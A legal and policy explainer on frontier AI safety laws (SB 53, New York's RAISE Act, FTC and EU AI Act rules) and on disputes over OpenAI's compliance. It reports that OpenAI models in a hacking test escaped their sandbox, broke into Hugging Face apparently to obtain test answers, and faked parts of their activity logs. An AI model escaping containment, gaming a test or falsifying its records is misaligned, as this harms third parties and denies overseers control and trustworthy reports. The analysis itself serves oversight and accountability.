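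A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework therefore need not cover a promise not to assist mass surveillance. The developer must publish any "generally applicable restrictions" on the use of a new model, but the statute sets no penalty for failing to enforce them.

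In its framework, the company has to describe its approach to ten matters, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards.

The company can also amend the framework without anyone's permission, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. The developer that promised filters blocking 99% of dangerous requests but reached only 96% would now break the law by releasing the model. If it lowers the figure to 95% and releases the model the next day, it apparently complies, and the public may not see the new figure for a month. Critics could meanwhile examine the summary of risk assessments that the developer must publish by release day.

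A vague framework is even easier to obey. Suppose a second developer promises only "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk" and also releases a model whose filters block 96%. The public faces the same danger from both models, but only the developer that promised 99% has clearly broken its framework. The Attorney General could argue that a framework with no real thresholds isn't the document the statute requires. That argument might work against an empty framework, but would be harder to win against a forty-page one that is carefully worded in general terms.

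### Reports, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

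The statute protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. These provisions don't protect disclosures to journalists, who exposed Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud.

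Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A developer that earns $3 billion a month takes in $1 million about every 15 minutes. The fine won't deter such a developer from releasing a model early to gain a week's revenue, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might. The statute also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a two-month breach could be one violation or many.

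Two provisions limit the law's effect on military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the act doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to suspend any customer who switches off its biological filters, but its Pentagon contract forbids suspension. If the Pentagon switches off the filters and the developer doesn't suspend it, the developer has broken its framework, but California probably can't penalise it because the contract forbade the suspension.

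### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as OpenAI's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its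 tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

The timing counts against OpenAI, because it published its clarification with the release that depended on it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning beforehand, and questioned the finding on autonomy because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

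Before SB 53, OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework would have been final. Now, if the Attorney General sued, a court could overrule it. The statute excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such defence for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI would therefore have to convince a judge that its reading was right, and an honest misreading would at most reduce the penalty.

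The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

### The attack OpenAI didn't have to report

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their isolated environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

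An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior".

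KQED takes that exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but this is debatable. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and Mission Local cites a METR report which found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The state would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes this judgement first, because nobody else may know there was anything to report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still considers it strong but told KQED that the work isn't finished.

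The duty to follow the framework could apply even if the duty to report didn't. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin and Johnston think one of the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which its framework requires safeguards before development can continue. If they are right and OpenAI lacked those safeguards, it may have broken SB 53 even if no one outside the company was hurt.

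### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have been considerably stricter than SB 53, but she had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

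New York's amended RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The amendment cut the penalties by 90%, according to the comparison in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
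| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can add detailed rules | Mostly the legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The new office may matter more than the higher penalty. It can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If frameworks turn out to be too vague, the office might be able to require more detail without a new statute. But its authority to dictate what a framework contains is untested, and a developer would probably challenge an ambitious rule in court.

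### When is a broken promise deceptive?

Promises outside these frameworks may still come under consumer protection law. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

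A promise therefore has to be specific enough that a reasonable person would rely on it. "We care deeply about safety" is too general. "We test every model for knowledge of biological weapons before release" is a factual claim that an investigator can check. "Appropriate human oversight" is in between. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's oversight was inappropriate, but might well succeed if the company had none.

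The closest AI case involved Ever, a photo storage app. Its maker, Everalbum, told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts, but kept them. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. Losing a model can hurt a company more than a fine. The case settled, so no court ruled on whether the promises were deceptive.

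Most later AI cases have involved claims about performance. In 2025, for example, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was only 53% accurate in tests on general writing. A promise about which customers a company will refuse is less obviously material to a buyer. But people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions over the Pentagon agreement, which suggests that some consumers choose a chatbot partly based on which customers the company accepts.

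A company can still withdraw a promise about data, but not always for data it has already collected. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had gathered under the old one. By analogy, an AI company that promised never to train on users' conversations probably couldn't delete the promise and then train on conversations it had already collected. Google's deletion of its weapons exclusion is different because it affected future projects, not customer data collected under the old terms.

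The FTC usually can't collect a fine for a company's first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act. It can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Consumers can't sue under section 5, so enforcement depends on whether the commissioners want to bring a case.

### California sues over OpenAI's safety assurances

States have their own versions of section 5, and California has used its version against a frontier developer. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was setting up an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).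 It sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. In an August report, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was strengthening its testing environments and monitoring.

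The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53, perhaps partly because the older laws cover more. OpenAI's statements about its testing could be misleading even if the attack wasn't reportable, and a judge can order the company to change its practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, plus any profits from the alleged violations.

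That figure is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but a single consumer law case can involve many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. It counted roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court counted OpenAI's statements similarly, the older law could cost the company far more than SB 53 would.

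According to the state's suit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. The state got the higher number by investigating, which readers of OpenAI's published framework can't do.

Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs generally must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be difficult for groups that no AI agent has attacked.

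### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act forbids some uses directly. In the earlier example, a school wanted its tutoring tool to score how bored each pupil sounds, and only a rule in OpenAI's usage policy, which OpenAI could delete, prevented this. If the school is in Lyon, Article 5 of the Act forbids it even if OpenAI deletes its rule.

The article bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, and lists tracking students' interest and attention as an example of what it covers. The tutoring tool uses the pupils' voices, so the ban prohibits the school from using it to score their boredom.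 If the tool judged boredom only from what the pupils typed, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because the content of text isn't biometric data. OpenAI's rule doesn't state such a limit, so in this respect it is stricter than the law.

The ban has an exception for medical or safety reasons. A device that helps an autistic pupil recognise other people's feelings could qualify. The Commission reads the exception narrowly, and an employer couldn't use it to justify monitoring its staff's general stress levels. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a system that warns a sleepy bus driver.

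Each member state names a market surveillance authority to enforce the ban. The parents can complain to this authority, which can investigate and order the school to stop. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A supplier with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. Member states decide how far fines apply to public bodies, so a state school might face only an order to stop.

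The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the fines since 2 August 2025, although several countries were late in naming their authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal left the existing bans in force.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence agency, or a contractor working for it, could therefore use emotion recognition on its own staff without breaching Article 5. If a police force then borrowed the system for ordinary criminal work, the Act would apply to that use. The exclusion covers most of the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about, so a European version of their dispute would also have to be settled by contract or other law.

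### How the EU uses signed commitments

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

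A developer that follows the code can use it to show that it is meeting its duties, at least until the EU adopts formal standards. A developer that hasn't signed has to show this in some other way. A signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest proof of compliance, and the Commission can then ask for other evidence. The Commission can fine signatories and non-signatories for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

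The code also leaves developers less freedom than SB 53 does. Their frameworks must cover risks that the code lists, including loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, and any update within five business days of confirming it. The developer still sets many of the thresholds, but an official can ask why a threshold is so high, backed by a law the developer didn't write.

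### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration has focused on removing obstacles to AI development while states have continued to legislate. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was stricter than those laws in how it defined a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the definition didn't require actual harm, so the Hugging Face attack might have been reportable.

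In July, Obernolte and Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

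Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would define what is safe? | Who would verify it? | What could follow? |
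|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Largely the developers, since the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | The regulator, through evaluations | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, when it decides whether to approve a model | The regulator, before release | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The regulator, which could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | A block, and liability to third parties for a model's unintended actions |

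The liability provision would let Hugging Face bring its own claim, whereas the penalty under SB 53 goes to the state. But most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

A power to block models also depends on having enough capable people to test them. In comments on an earlier governance blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that a federal gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre). If the centre can examine two models a month and companies release five, it has to approve some with little scrutiny or delay them all. The institute thought government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

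### Do these laws protect the largest companies?

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help the company keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. The worry is reasonable, since companies with more compliance lawyers can handle the paperwork more easily.

This objection is weak against SB 53 as enacted, because the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report critical incidents. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill anyway, while Anthropic, which has to comply with it, supported it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom raised the opposite concern when he vetoed Wiener's earlier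 bill, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

The objection is much stronger against requiring approval before release. A two-month wait costs a large company some revenue, but a start-up with one model and four months of cash might not survive it. Congress could set a deadline for the regulator's decision, or it could exempt small companies, though a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

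Critics also worry that legislators will lock in poor standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work". He wants the government to rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. They could update their tests quickly, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them.

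SB 53 sets no safety standard, so it can hardly lock in a bad one. Its definitions could become outdated, so from 2027 a state department must recommend updates to them every year. The EU's list of bans is more rigid because, although the Commission has to review it annually, changing it takes new legislation.

Penalising broken promises may also lead companies to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and its competitors' progress explains the change well enough, so the timing is weak evidence that the law caused it. But lawyers advising developers now have good reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to". Legislators can counter this by specifying what commitments must contain, as the EU's code partly does for the companies that sign it. They then have to decide what counts as adequate safeguards,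 a decision California left to developers.
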